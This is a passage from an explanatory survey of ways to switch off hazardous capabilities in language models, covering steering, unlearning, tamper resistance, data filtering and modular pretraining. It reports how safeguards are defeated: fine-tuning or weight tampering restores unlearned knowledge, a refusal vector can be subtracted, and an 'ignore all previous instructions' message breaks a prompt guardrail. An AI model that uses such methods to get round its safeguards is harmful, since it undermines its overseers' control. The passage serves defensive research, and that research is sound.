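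The settings chosen under the three-point limit still lowered scores by about 10 points on average on GSM8K, a school mathematics test that Raj had not used to choose them. The sample was only 64 questions, and the drop was statistically clear in just 14 of 56 cases. Still, the result shows how an operator could find nothing wrong on MMLU and miss a loss elsewhere.

Raj also found that refusal steering that worked on multiple-choice questions did little in free conversation. On a scale from 0 to 4, the average refusal score was 2.62 without steering and 2.51 with steering towards refusal. Lee and colleagues had pushed refusals above 90% in most of their models with an unconditional vector. Steering strength probably explains part of the difference, because Raj excluded any setting that damaged general ability and Lee and colleagues did not. A vector weak enough to apply to every request without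 damaging general ability may be too weak to make a model refuse.

### Does the effect hold?

Steering also works unevenly from one prompt to the next, which averages hide. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) built vectors from seven types of prompt. All seven had the intended effect on average, but each often had the opposite effect on individual examples. A follow-up, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), attributes this to how the model represents a behaviour, not to the wording of the examples. If the behaviour has no single coherent direction, better examples won't produce a reliable vector. A switch has a serious fault if its vector makes a few hazardous answers more likely, even if it suppresses most of them.

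A model can also return to the question partway through an answer while the steering continues. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked five models everyday questions while boosting an SAE feature for an unrelated topic. In one case, Llama-3.3-70B was asked how to calculate a probability and began to write about standing, sitting and lying down. It then wrote that it had made a mistake and gave a mostly sound explanation of probability. Such recoveries occurred in 3.8% of its answers and in fewer than 1% of the smaller models' answers. Without steering, none of 7,892 answers contained a restart.

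Instructing the 70B model to get back on track if it went off topic raised its self-correction rate to 14.8%, and any user could type such an instruction. But the steering in this experiment forced an irrelevant topic into the answer, which gave the model obvious nonsense to react to. An unsteered model given an off-topic opening also corrected itself in 7% to 13.5% of cases. A polite refusal or a plausible wrong answer gives the model less to react to, so these rates may not apply to a capability switch. McKenzie and colleagues still warn that the same tendency could interfere with steering meant to keep a model safe.

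### Steering as a switch

Like a classifier, steering leaves the weights unchanged, so the operator can reverse it at once or apply it to some users only. It is also quick to prepare. Lee and colleagues report that most of their experiments, including the search for a threshold, take less than an hour to repeat. Muhamed and colleagues built a guardrail without any hazardous text by searching a public catalogue of SAE features for "Biology" or "Cybersecurity" and clamping the 20 most relevant. This suppressed more than RMU did, but they picked the threshold by comparing test results, so the figures are somewhat optimistic. The method also needs an existing SAE that fits the model. Still, an operator facing a new danger could have a rough switch running before it had trained a new text classifier.

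Steering is quick to apply because it doesn't change the model itself, but that is also its main weakness. The software has to apply the right vector at the right layer and strength on every forward pass (the computation that produces each new token), and the model has its full capabilities on any pass without it. Applying the vector with the wrong sign is worse than leaving it out, because subtracting the refusal vector makes the model comply with requests it would otherwise have refused.

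The settings do not transfer between models either. In Raj's tests, the best layers were near the middle of three models but about two thirds of the way through the fourth. In Lee and colleagues' tests, thresholds between 0 and 0.1 suited one model, while another needed 0.4 to 0.6. As with probes, an operator would therefore have to repeat this work for each model it releases.

On a hosted model, these are engineering problems that the operator can test for and correct. If the weights are released, the switch protects no better than an external filter, because removing the steering code is trivial, as Khoriaty and colleagues point out.

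## Does unlearning remove a capability, and can it be reversed?

Unlearning changes a model's weights once, by further training. The altered model then runs without extra software, whereas steering needs software that acts on every token. Li and colleagues expected unlearning to be safer than refusal training, because a jailbreak can't extract knowledge that a model no longer has. In most later experiments, the usual methods hid much of the knowledge instead of erasing it.

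Ideally, the altered model would behave as if the chosen material had never been in its training data. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, uses the term "exact unlearning" for methods that guarantee this and considers them infeasible for large language models. Practical methods approximate this result using a forget set, which is text on the subject to be removed, and a retain set, which is text on material the model should still know.

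### From gradient ascent to NPO

Ordinary training adjusts the weights so that the training text becomes more probable. Gradient ascent reverses that step on the forget set. It minimizes the loss

L = average of log π(y|x)

where π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives to the text y after the text x. This loss has no lower limit. Cutting a sentence's probability from 10% to 1% lowers it by 2.3, and cutting it from 0.001% to 0.0001% lowers it by another 2.3. Training therefore keeps pushing just as hard on text that the model can no longer produce, and it changes weights that other abilities need.

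Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call the result "catastrophic collapse". In their tests, the model's performance on other tasks soon dropped to zero and it wrote gibberish. Developers usually add a term that trains the model normally on the retain set, but this is often not enough. In tests by Li and colleagues, LLMU, which uses gradient ascent, lowered Zephyr-7B's WMDP biology score only from 65.5% to 59.5%, while the model's MMLU score fell from 58.5% to 45.2%.

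Negative preference optimization (NPO) changes the loss so that the pressure fades:

L = average of (2/β) · log(1 + r^β), with r = π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)

Here π₀ is the original model's probability for the same text and β is a setting. The loss cannot fall below zero. NPO multiplies each example's gradient-ascent update by 2r^β / (1 + r^β). If β is 1, this factor is 1 at the start, when r is 1, and about 0.02 once the text has become a hundred times less probable. As β approaches zero, NPO approaches gradient ascent.

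Zhang and colleagues tested NPO on a model that had learned the biographies of 200 invented authors. NPO could make the model forget half of them with reasonable results, whereas earlier methods struggled with a tenth. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) applied plain NPO to a broader target, hazardous science, in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*. Their models collapsed too, and they had to add a retain term.

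### RMU and circuit breakers

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) trains on the model's activations instead of its output. Its loss has two terms:

L = average over forget set of ‖M(x) − c·u‖² + α · average over retain set of ‖M(x) − M₀(x)‖²

M(x) are the activations at one chosen layer of the model in training, and M₀(x) are those of the unchanged original. The vector u has a random direction that stays fixed during training, c sets its length, and α sets the balance between the terms. The forget term pulls the activations for every hazardous text towards the same meaningless point, so the later layers receive little useful information. The retain term penalizes any change in the activations for ordinary text.

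Li and colleagues first published the method under the name CUT, with a target that pointed from "expert" towards "novice" in the model's activations. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) describes the final form, which uses the random vector. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) finds that the method works when the strength c exceeds the usual length of the activation vectors for the forget set.

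CUT lowered Zephyr-7B's biology score from 65.5% to 29.3%, removing 89% of its accuracy above chance, and its cyber score from 42.9% to 24.9%. Overall MMLU fell by only 1.5 points, although scores in neighbouring subjects fell steeply. Li and colleagues needed to update only three layers. According to Łucki and colleagues, an RMU model writes gibberish rather than refusing, because a hazardous term in the prompt distorts the activations for all later tokens.

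Circuit breakers, from Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, keep the retain term almost unchanged but replace the random target. For harmful text they minimize

max(0, cos(M(x), M₀(x)))

where cos is the cosine similarity between the new activations and the original ones. The loss reaches zero when the two vectors are at right angles, so that the new activations no longer point in the direction that produced the harmful answer. Zou and colleagues train mainly on harmful answers and often leave out the requests that led to them. The circuit breaker should therefore respond to what the model is about to write, however the user phrased the question. On Llama-3-8B, the average success rate of undisguised harmful requests and nine kinds of attack fell from 38.1% to 3.8%. Scores on a conversation test, MT-Bench, barely moved.

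### Hidden or removed?

Fine-tuning on text outside the forget set can restore most of the knowledge that unlearning seemed to remove, which means the knowledge was not erased. Łucki and colleagues tested a version of Zephyr whose score on WMDP biology had fallen from 64.4% to 29.9% after unlearning with RMU. Fine-tuning it on ten texts about ordinary biology, none of them from the forget set, raised the score to 61.6% and so recovered about 92% of the loss. A version unlearned with NPO recovered only to 52.7%, but NPO had also done more damage to the model's general knowledge.

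They also undid RMU without changing any weights, by removing one direction from the activations of each layer. This brought the score to 64.7%, slightly above the original. An earlier attempt to read the answers directly from the activations had found almost nothing because the altered layers were blocking the computation. Li and colleagues' linear probe had similarly found little.

Fine-tuning can teach a model new facts, so Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tested whether it also recovers unlearned facts that are absent from the retraining data. They collected facts that cannot be worked out from one another, such as the years of unconnected historical events, and made Llama 3 8B unlearn all of them. They then retrained the model on 628 of the facts and tested it on 157 others. For every unlearning method that left general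 performance mostly intact, the retrained model reached at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model achieved after the same retraining. The 628 facts contained no information about the 157, so the answers must still have been in the weights after unlearning.

The 88% is a ratio of raw scores, so it slightly overstates the recovery. If the original model scored 70% on four-choice questions, 88% of that would be 61.6%, which is 81% of the original model's accuracy above chance. Deeb and Roger also note that their method tests facts and not skills such as programming, because practising one part of a skill helps with the rest.

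They found one exception. When they taught the model invented birthdays by fine-tuning and then made it forget them, two of the three methods allowed less than 35% recovery. Knowledge from a brief fine-tuning run may be easier to erase than knowledge from pretraining. NPO's success with the invented authors is therefore weak evidence that it would erase knowledge of virology, which models learn in pretraining.

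Che, Casper and colleagues compared eight unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025). They tested each altered model against five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of tampering with its weights or activations. The fine-tuning attacks used no more than 128 examples and 16 training steps. The table shows accuracy on WMDP biology for five of the methods, along with two measures of collateral loss. RepNoise and TAR are designed to resist retraining.

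| Method | After unlearning | After best prompt attack | After best tampering attack | MMLU | MT-Bench (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% | 64% | 7.8 |
| Gradient ascent with retain term | 25% | 27% | 67% | 52% | 1.3 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 59% | 6.8 |
| Circuit breakers | 26% | 28% | 66% | 61% | 7.6 |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 59% | 7.1 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 54% | 1.2 |

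Before the tampering, circuit breakers looked best, leaving little of the knowledge in the model and doing little damage to its other abilities. Afterwards, the model had regained about 91% of its original accuracy above chance. For six of the eight methods, a single training step on 64 examples raised the score by more than 25 points. That is far too little training to teach a model the subject from scratch.

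Two evaluations from 2026 also found that retraining can restore accuracy after unlearning. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, retraining raised the accuracy of an RMU version of Zephyr by 28 points from near chance. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, retraining an NPO version of Zephyr on 60 examples from the forget set raised its accuracy on WMDP biology from 26% to 63%, about what the unaltered model scored in Łucki's tests.

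However, a rising score does not always mean that hidden knowledge has come back. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* also retrained a version of Zephyr that gradient ascent had badly damaged. Accuracy on the forgotten subject rose by 17 points, but accuracy on general questions rose from 26% to 55%, so the retraining had mostly repaired the damage. Low scores can also mislead. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) shows that small changes near a model's output can ruin its test results while its internal features stay intact.

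*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the recovery is fast because existing methods mainly change activations along their dominant components, the few directions in which activations vary most, and retraining easily reverses those changes. This fits Łucki and colleagues' finding that deleting 0.9% of the RMU model's weights raised its score to 54%.

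### Why a hosted model is safer

Retraining requires the weights, or an operator willing to retrain them on request. A user who can only send prompts has much weaker tools. In Che and colleagues' comparison, the best prompt attack added at most 14 points to any method's score, and at most two for five of the eight methods. Tampering added between 31 and 47 points for every method except TAR. For a hosted model without a fine-tuning service, hiding knowledge may therefore work nearly as well as removing it.

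Prompts can recover some of the capability that unlearning suppresses. Łucki and colleagues found a string of text that raised the RMU model's score from 29.9% to 53.9% when placed before the questions. They needed the model's weights to find it, but someone who stole the weights could publish such a string for others to use. Deeb and Roger also point to earlier work in which people extracted hazardous information from an RMU model with hand-written jailbreaks. Unlearning is best used on a hosted model as a layer behind a classifier, so that a request the classifier wrongly allows reaches a model with poor access to knowledge of the subject.

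A fine-tuning service removes most of this advantage. The operator might screen customers' training data for hazardous material, but ten texts about ordinary biology would pass any reasonable screen. Li and colleagues suggest a better order, in which the operator applies unlearning after the customer fine-tunes the model but before the customer can use it. The operator would have to do this for each customer's model and check that unlearning hasn't damaged what the customer paid for.

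### Two checkpoints or an adapter

The ease of recovering an unlearned capability helps attackers, but the operator doesn't depend on it. Unlearning produces a second set of weights, and the operator can keep the first. The operator then turns the capability off or on by choosing which checkpoint (saved copy of a model's weights) to run, and switching back restores the original model exactly. A second copy of a model with seven billion weights takes up about 14 GB at two bytes per weight. Storing it is cheap, but an operator who wants to offer both versions at once has to load both into the memory of expensive chips.

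In 2024, Li and colleagues proposed giving the public the unlearned model and giving the original to approved users, such as virologists and security professionals. They reasoned that unlearning cyber knowledge may hurt defenders as much as attackers. Anthropic later divided its users similarly with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but used classifiers instead of altering the weights.

An adapter is a smaller alternative. The most common kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves the original weight matrix W alone and trains two thin matrices, A and B, whose product is added to it. *SLIM* (2024) writes the choice between using and discarding an adapter as a factor R that is either 0 or 1:

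y = (W + R·B·A)x

The model runs with the adapter when R = 1 and is the original model again when R = 0. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. An adapter of rank 16, whose thin matrices are 16 numbers wide, has only 131,072, or about 0.8% as many.

*LUNE* (2025) performs unlearning by training only such an adapter, and Zou and colleagues also trained their circuit breakers as adapters. An operator could in principle keep a separate adapter for each dangerous subject. A review, *Low-Rank Adaptation for Foundation Models* (2025), describes a method that keeps successive unlearning adapters from interfering with one another. For image generators, *UnHype* (2026) trains a small network to produce an unlearning adapter on demand for any concept named in words. For a harmless concept, the adapter's weights are close to zero, so the image model works as usual.

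How fast an adapter can be switched depends on how the software applies it. If the software keeps the adapter separate, it can attach or detach it quickly but must do extra calculations for every token. *Sparse High Rank Adapters* (2024) puts the added delay at up to 30%. The software can instead merge the adapter by adding the product of A and B to W, which avoids the extra calculations, and subtract it to switch back. In *Empower Vision Applications with LoRA LMM* (2024), a system for image tasks on server chips, each adapter took up 43 MB, and merging or removing one took less than 10 milliseconds. The same system can serve requests that need different adapters at the same time. Switching is harder on some hardware, such as Apple's Neural Engine, which fixes a model's weights when the program is compiled. *Orion* (2026) avoids this by feeding the adapter in as an input.

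These sources measure adapters made for other purposes, but an unlearning adapter has the same mathematical form and should add about the same overhead. The drawback is that if the software fails to attach the adapter, the full model answers with the capability intact, so the switch fails open. A server that holds only the unlearned checkpoint does not have this problem.

### Imitating unlearning at runtime

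Thaker, Maurya and colleagues (2024) found in *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* that, on common unlearning tests, instructing a model to avoid a subject or filtering its answers gave results comparable to fine-tuning, without any training. They took this partly as a criticism of the tests, because the scores did not distinguish a model that had lost its knowledge from one that had been instructed to withhold it. *ICCU* (2026) continues this line of work with refusal rules placed in the prompt.

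On WMDP, simple instructions do worse than altered weights. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), a study of research ideas written by people and by language models, includes a small comparison in which prompting lowered a model's biology score from 70.9% to 40.3%, while RMU lowered it to 28.3%. Prompting also lowered MMLU by almost 20 points and MT-Bench from 7.99 to 1.92, so it harmed conversations unrelated to biology. It did better than RMU on the cyber questions, where RMU hardly lowered the score. That result conflicts with Li and colleagues' finding, so the comparison deserves some caution.

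Users can also get a model to ignore its instructions. *DUET* (2026) used an optimized prompt to make a model withhold what it knew about Harry Potter, but the prompt largely stopped working when a user's message told the model to ignore all previous instructions. *DUET* then trained a model to copy the prompted model's behaviour. The same message had little effect on the trained model, because its behaviour didn't depend on an instruction in the prompt.

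*Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (2024) describes a different approach, ECO, in which a classifier checks each prompt for the forbidden subject. If it finds a match, ECO adds noise to the prompt's embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens before the first layer. Llama-3-70B could still respond to these corrupted prompts but could not repeat them. Łucki and colleagues acknowledge that ECO scored better than RMU on WMDP, but they refuse to call it unlearning. They argue that it is a safety filter that returns noise instead of a refusal, and that an attacker only has to fool the classifier. Inserting spaces between the letters of a dangerous word might be enough to fool one version, though they did not test this.

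The label matters little for a temporary switch on a hosted model, because the operator can immediately turn off the noise or delete an instruction.

### Making removal last

Durable removal matters most to developers who release a model's weights or worry that they will be stolen. Even if the capability cannot be restored in the altered model, a developer can still reverse the change by keeping a secure copy of the original.

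Tamper-resistant training exposes the model to simulated fine-tuning attacks while it unlearns, and rewards it for not relearning what was removed. TAR, the best-known example, held the model's WMDP biology score to 36% under the strongest attack in tests by Che and colleagues. But it also damaged the model's general abilities. The model scored 1.2 on MT-Bench and often struggled to write fluent text. Deeb and Roger note that TAR is vulnerable to fine-tuning with adapters. They also defeated RepNoise, which scrambles the activations for harmful text, by trying many different training settings.

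Papers on newer defences report better results. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* adds a step called BECON to NPO, and the resulting model scored only 36% after the 60-example retraining that had brought plain NPO back to 63%. Xiao and colleagues target the minor components of the activations, where retraining reverses changes less easily. There is reason to wait for outside tests before relying on either method, because Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) found in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that simple, well-known attacks got past several published defences for open models, even without harmful fine-tuning. Defences are also hard to compare because each team chooses its own attacks and measures. *TamperBench* (2026) addresses this by running the same nine attacks on 21 open models.

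Distillation, which trains one model to copy another's output probabilities, has a clearer rationale. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model until its outputs matched the English-only model's almost perfectly. It still relearned Korean much faster than the English-only model learned it, so the near-perfect match had left the ability in the weights. When they trained a new, randomly initialized model on the same outputs, it later learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did, because neither its starting weights nor the outputs it copied contained any Korean.

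Their recipe is therefore to unlearn first and distil afterwards. To save computing power, a variant called UNDO only partly erases the unlearned model before repairing it:

θ_start = (1 − α) · θ_unlearned + α · β · N

θ stands for the weights, N for random numbers, and β for the size of the noise. Nothing is erased when α is 0, and the model starts from scratch when α and β are both 1. A larger α slows relearning, but the repair then takes more computing power. A model treated with UNDO at its strongest setting resisted relearning as well as one trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, and UNDO used 60% to 80% of the computing power needed for that training.

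That result comes from small models trained on languages and arithmetic. On WMDP, with the two-billion-weight model Gemma-2-2B and α at 0.25, UNDO also slowed relearning, but MMLU fell by 4.88 points and some other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee, Foote and colleagues suspect they trained too little, since they used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining. A developer that already plans to distil a large model into a cheaper one could add the unlearning step with little extra compute. For anyone else, the strongest setting takes more than half as much compute as training a new model without the dangerous material.

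## Can a model be built with parts that switch off?

Unlearning has to remove knowledge that pretraining has already spread through the weights. A developer that has not yet trained its model can avoid that problem in two ways. It can leave the dangerous material out of the training data, which is called data filtering, or it can keep the material and confine what the model learns from it to a module, a group of weights that the operator can leave out when the model runs. Only the second method lets the operator turn the capability off at runtime. Researchers still use data filtering as the standard for judging modules, because a model cannot store facts that its training text never contained.

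### Data filtering as the yardstick

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to keep medical knowledge out of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights while preserving knowledge of related subjects such as biology. A classifier marked the medical material in a large collection of educational web pages. For some models they left out every marked page, and for others only the marked tokens, because a page about something else may contain two sentences about a drug.

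Leaving out tokens removed the same amount of medical knowledge with less harm to knowledge of biology. The largest filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical examination questions, with no noticeable loss on the other subjects tested. Filtering was also ten times as resistant to retraining as a leading unlearning method. The token-filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did, although a model that knows no medicine might be expected to have trouble recognizing them.

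However, filtering produces a model with one fixed set of abilities. A company that wants a version with advanced virology for a vetted laboratory and a version without it for everyone else has to train two models, as Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* points out. To switch four subjects independently, the company would need 2⁴ = 16 pretraining runs.

Filtering also depends on accurate labels. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier classifier for hazardous biology that found 98% of the relevant material. But only 44% of what it flagged was relevant, so using it meant throwing away over 8% of the training data.

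### The compute ratio

Most of the models in this research are too small to give meaningful scores on WMDP, so researchers measure the models' loss instead. Loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. Better predictions give a lower loss. Loss is hard to interpret because it falls quickly early in training, while later each small improvement takes a lot of computing power.

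Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, therefore convert loss into training time. They train an ordinary model on all the data, record its loss on each subject about 100 times along the way and fit a smooth curve to the results. For a model with something removed, they look up when the ordinary model had the same loss:

compute ratio = s(loss of the altered model) / s(final loss of the ordinary model)

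Here s(ℓ) is the training step at which the ordinary model reached loss ℓ. A ratio of 1 means the altered model predicts the subject as well as the ordinary one, and a ratio of 0 means it does no better than an untrained model.

In one experiment, researchers switched off the topic of deadlines in a model. Its ratio on children's stories about deadlines was then 0.61, meaning it predicted them as well as the ordinary model did 61% of the way through training. The ability was weaker but far from absent, because most of what helps to predict these stories is plain English and common plots, which a model can also learn from other stories.

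The drop from 1 to 0.61 can also correspond to a small difference in loss. Loss roughly follows a power law, A · s^(−α), where s is the number of training steps and A and α are constants. If α were 0.1 (an invented value), the loss at 61% of training would be only 5% higher than the final loss (0.61^(−0.1) ≈ 1.05).

Rathi and Radford used a similar measure and found a far larger effect. An ordinary model needed only a 7,000th of the computing power (a ratio of about 0.00014) to match their largest token-filtered model on medical text. It needed about a 30th to match the model trained without the marked documents. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew.

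### Sending the gradient to chosen weights

In ordinary training, the program calculates a gradient for every weight, a number that shows how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Gradient routing, introduced by Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, blocks some of these steps depending on the text. In its simplest form, the update for each weight w is

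w ← w − η · m · g

where g is the gradient, η is the step size and m is a mask. For a text about virology, m is 1 for the weights set aside for virology and 0 for all the others. The whole model still takes part in predicting the text, but only the designated weights learn from it. After training, the developer can delete them.

Cloud and colleagues first tested this on a model with 28 million weights, trained on children's stories. They wanted to remove its ability to predict stories that mentioned forests, trees or woodland, which made up about a fifth of the stories. When every such story was labeled, filtering was the hardest method to undo by retraining. When some labels were missing, gradient routing removed more of the ability than filtering did, but the model also became worse at predicting the other stories.

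They explain this result by an effect they call absorption. Training on the labelled stories makes the designated weights good at predicting anything to do with forests. When an unlabelled forest story appears, these weights are active and already predict much of it, so little error remains for the other weights to learn from. Filtering can't compensate for missing labels in this way, because unlabelled stories stay in the training data.

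Shilov and colleagues later found more direct evidence of absorption in models trained on English and Spanish stories. Training updates from Spanish text fell mainly on the weights designated for Spanish, even with all masks off. In one run, a fifth of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. Without its Spanish weights, the model from that run predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens.

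In a larger test, Cloud and colleagues routed just 20 tokens related to virology, including "virus" and "influenza", in a model with 700 million weights. Deleting the designated weights badly damaged the model's predictions on all text, so they had to retrain it briefly on ordinary web pages. They then trained it on two hazardous biology texts to see how much of the removed knowledge would return. Its loss on such texts remained 0.18 above the original level, compared with 0.03 on ordinary text. The removal extended well beyond the 20 tokens, but the damage from the deletion showed that the rest of the model had not learned to work without the deleted weights.

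### Taking biology out of a Wikipedia model

Selective gradient masking (SGTM), a method from Shilov and colleagues, addresses that weakness by sometimes training the model without the removable part. It also masks the gradients of the weights, whereas the original version masked gradients at the activations, which disrupted training more and let some forbidden material change other weights.

They trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia, about 3.7 billion tokens, of which 3.7% came from articles labelled as biology. In each layer they set aside one of the 32 attention heads (parallel units of the attention block) and 64 of the 4,096 units in the MLP block. The training followed three rules.

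| Training text | Weights used to predict it | Weights that learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Articles labelled as biology | All | Only the biology weights |
| A random tenth of the other articles | All except the biology weights | All except the biology weights |
| The remaining articles | All | All |

Absorption has to work on the unmasked articles, since an article about medicine may contain much biology. For comparison, Shilov and colleagues trained one model with a weak filter, which dropped only the biology articles, and one with a strict filter, which also dropped articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The table restates their results as compute ratios, which they estimated from ordinary models of four sizes, not from points along a single run.

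| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 0.05 | 0.93 | 1.10 |
| Strict filter | 0.04 | 0.33 | 1.15 |
| SGTM with biology off | 0.01 | 0.62 | 0.95 |

SGTM removed slightly more biology than either filter. Its loss on general knowledge was equivalent to about 5% of the computing power, or 6% by another figure in the same paper. The filtered models score above 1 on general knowledge because the training time saved on biology went to other subjects. SGTM lost more in the subjects neighbouring biology, where its ratio fell to 0.62, which is better than the strict filter's but much worse than the weak filter's.

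The team then retrained each model on a mixture that was half biology, until it predicted biology as well as an ordinary model. The model treated with RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles activations on the forbidden subject, needed 13 million tokens of biology. The SGTM model needed 92 million, the same as the strictly filtered model, and the weakly filtered one needed 85 million. The training data contained about 137 million tokens of biology articles, so an attacker would need about two thirds as much biology text to restore the SGTM model. This is still easy for encyclopedia biology, because the text is free to download.

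Part of the removal may be shallower than these totals suggest. Shilov and colleagues compared an SGTM model with a weakly filtered model of about equal general ability. The SGTM model recovered biology knowledge faster at first, and then both followed the same recovery trajectory.

For a switch, the model's performance with the part left in also matters. With the settings above, the complete SGTM model had a ratio of only 0.15 on biology, so switching the subject back on restored very little. The team got a better result by giving biology four times as many MLP units and letting biology text change some shared weights. The ratio was then 0.70 with biology on and 0.12 with it off, and the complete model remained close to an ordinary one on everything else. These were early findings from a side experiment, but they show a trade-off between fully isolating a subject and having a useful "on"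 position.

### GRAM: a core and several modules

AE Studio, a technology company, and Anthropic extended the idea to several subjects in July 2026. Their method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), places small extra MLPs beside the main one in every layer and adds up the results:

h_out = m₁ · E₁(h_in) + m₂ · E₂(h_in) + … + m_N · E_N(h_in)

E₁ is the core MLP, and the other Es are modules, one for each subject. Each m is 1 if that part is on and 0 if it is off, and m₁ is always 1. With modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a specialized programming language, in that order, the setting (1, 0, 1, 1, 1) gives the full model without virology. Four modules allow 16 settings, and the operator can switch between them without any training.

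Many current language models also have parallel MLPs, known as experts. A small network inside the model, called the router, learns which experts should process each token, and the developer has little control over what each expert learns. In GRAM, which has no router, labels on the text determine which module learns during training, and the operator decides which modules run afterwards.

Roland and colleagues use different training rules for general text and for the special subjects:

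- On general text, the core predicts and learns. Some of the time, one module chosen at random joins in and learns too. This keeps the model's general ability steady whichever modules are on. When the team left this step out, the compute ratio on general stories was 0.98 with every module off but 0.87 with one on.
- On virology text, the core and the virology module predict together. The module always learns from the text. The rest of the model learns from it only part of the time, with a probability of 0.3 in the experiment on stories and 0.5 in the one on scientific subjects.

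Some virology therefore enters the shared weights by design. In tests on stories, setting that probability to 0 gave ratios of 0.69 for topics that were off and 0.88 for topics that were on. Setting it to 1 gave 0.89 and 1.04. An operator who wants the cleanest removal must therefore accept a weaker model for users allowed the full version.

### Stories, viruses and seven sizes

In the story experiment, Roland and colleagues trained a model with 26 million weights on two million short stories covering 48 topics. Four topics had modules, and the other 44 formed the general text. They compared GRAM with filtering, adapters and MaxEnt, an unlearning method that trains a finished model to spread its predictions evenly on forbidden text. The table shows average compute ratios. For the last column, they fine-tuned each model on 128 passages from each removed topic.

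| Method | General stories | Topics left on | Topics switched off | Switched off, then fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM came very close to filtering in every column, with one training run instead of five. But on this scale, even filtering left most of the model's ability to predict a removed topic in place. The adapters had lower ratios on the removed topics, but the general model was also weaker.

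In one example, a story began with a boy called Samuel who woke before dawn to a strange whirring sound outside. With the module for alien encounters on, the model continued with a small, glowing alien in the yard. When the module was off, the story was still coherent, but Samuel saw tiny robots working in the fields instead.

When the team raised the number of modules from four to 20 while keeping the total amount of special text fixed, general ability and performance in the topics left on barely changed. The ratio for the removed topics rose modestly, within a range of about 0.65 to 0.74.

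For a more realistic test, Roland and colleagues trained models with 800 million weights on 16 billion tokens of web pages, program code and scientific papers. They added about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a little-used programming language that stood in for specialized code. Each module was a tenth as wide as the core MLP. GRAM again roughly matched filtering, on the subjects left on and on those switched off. In a sentence about the herpes virus, switching off virology made technical words such as "latency" harder for the model to predict but barely affected ordinary words.

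To test whether the knowledge could come back, Roland and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 512 passages from a removed subject, about 0.5 million tokens. They allowed up to 200 passes over the text and kept the best result. GRAM resisted about as well as filtering, but the fine-tuning mostly reversed MaxEnt's removal. The attack was mild, however, because it used only about 1.3% of the subject's original training text. Shilov and colleagues continued theirs until the biology knowledge had fully returned. Roland and colleagues expect that a better-equipped attacker would partly restore the knowledge even in a filtered model.

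The removal also looks weaker than in the Wikipedia experiment. In a single run of a model with 200 million weights, GRAM's ratio on the removed subjects was 0.69, compared with 0.01 for biology under SGTM. Much of the gap is probably because the special text was scarce. Each subject made up 0.25% of the training data, so the ordinary model had gained little from it, and deleting a module can remove only that gain. The core presumably also learned some virology from general web pages.

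The last experiment repeated the training at seven sizes from 50 million to five billion weights, with proportionally more data for larger models. GRAM, adapters and filtering gave similar results at every size, and all three removed more of the capability, relative to an ordinary model, as size increased. Roland and colleagues suggest that a small model mostly learns general language, which it can pick up from any text, while a larger model also learns the specialist material and so loses more when that material is missing.

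This trend is encouraging for developers of much larger models, but three details weaken the evidence for it. The team trained only one model per method at two billion weights and above, so it's unknown how much these results would vary between runs. GRAM's result with virology left on jumped above the trend at five billion weights, which the team traces to a change in how they combined training updates at that size. The team also kept the fine-tuning attack at 0.5 million tokens while the training data grew. The attack text equaled about a fifth of the original text on a subject for the smallest model but only 0.2% for the largest, so the larger models faced a relatively weaker attack.

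Absolute ability in the removed subjects can also rise while the compute ratio falls. Roland and colleagues note that the bigger models were still better at those subjects than the smaller ones. A falling ratio therefore doesn't show that a developer's next model will stay below a fixed level of danger, such as the ability to guide a novice through a laboratory procedure.

### Modules or adapters

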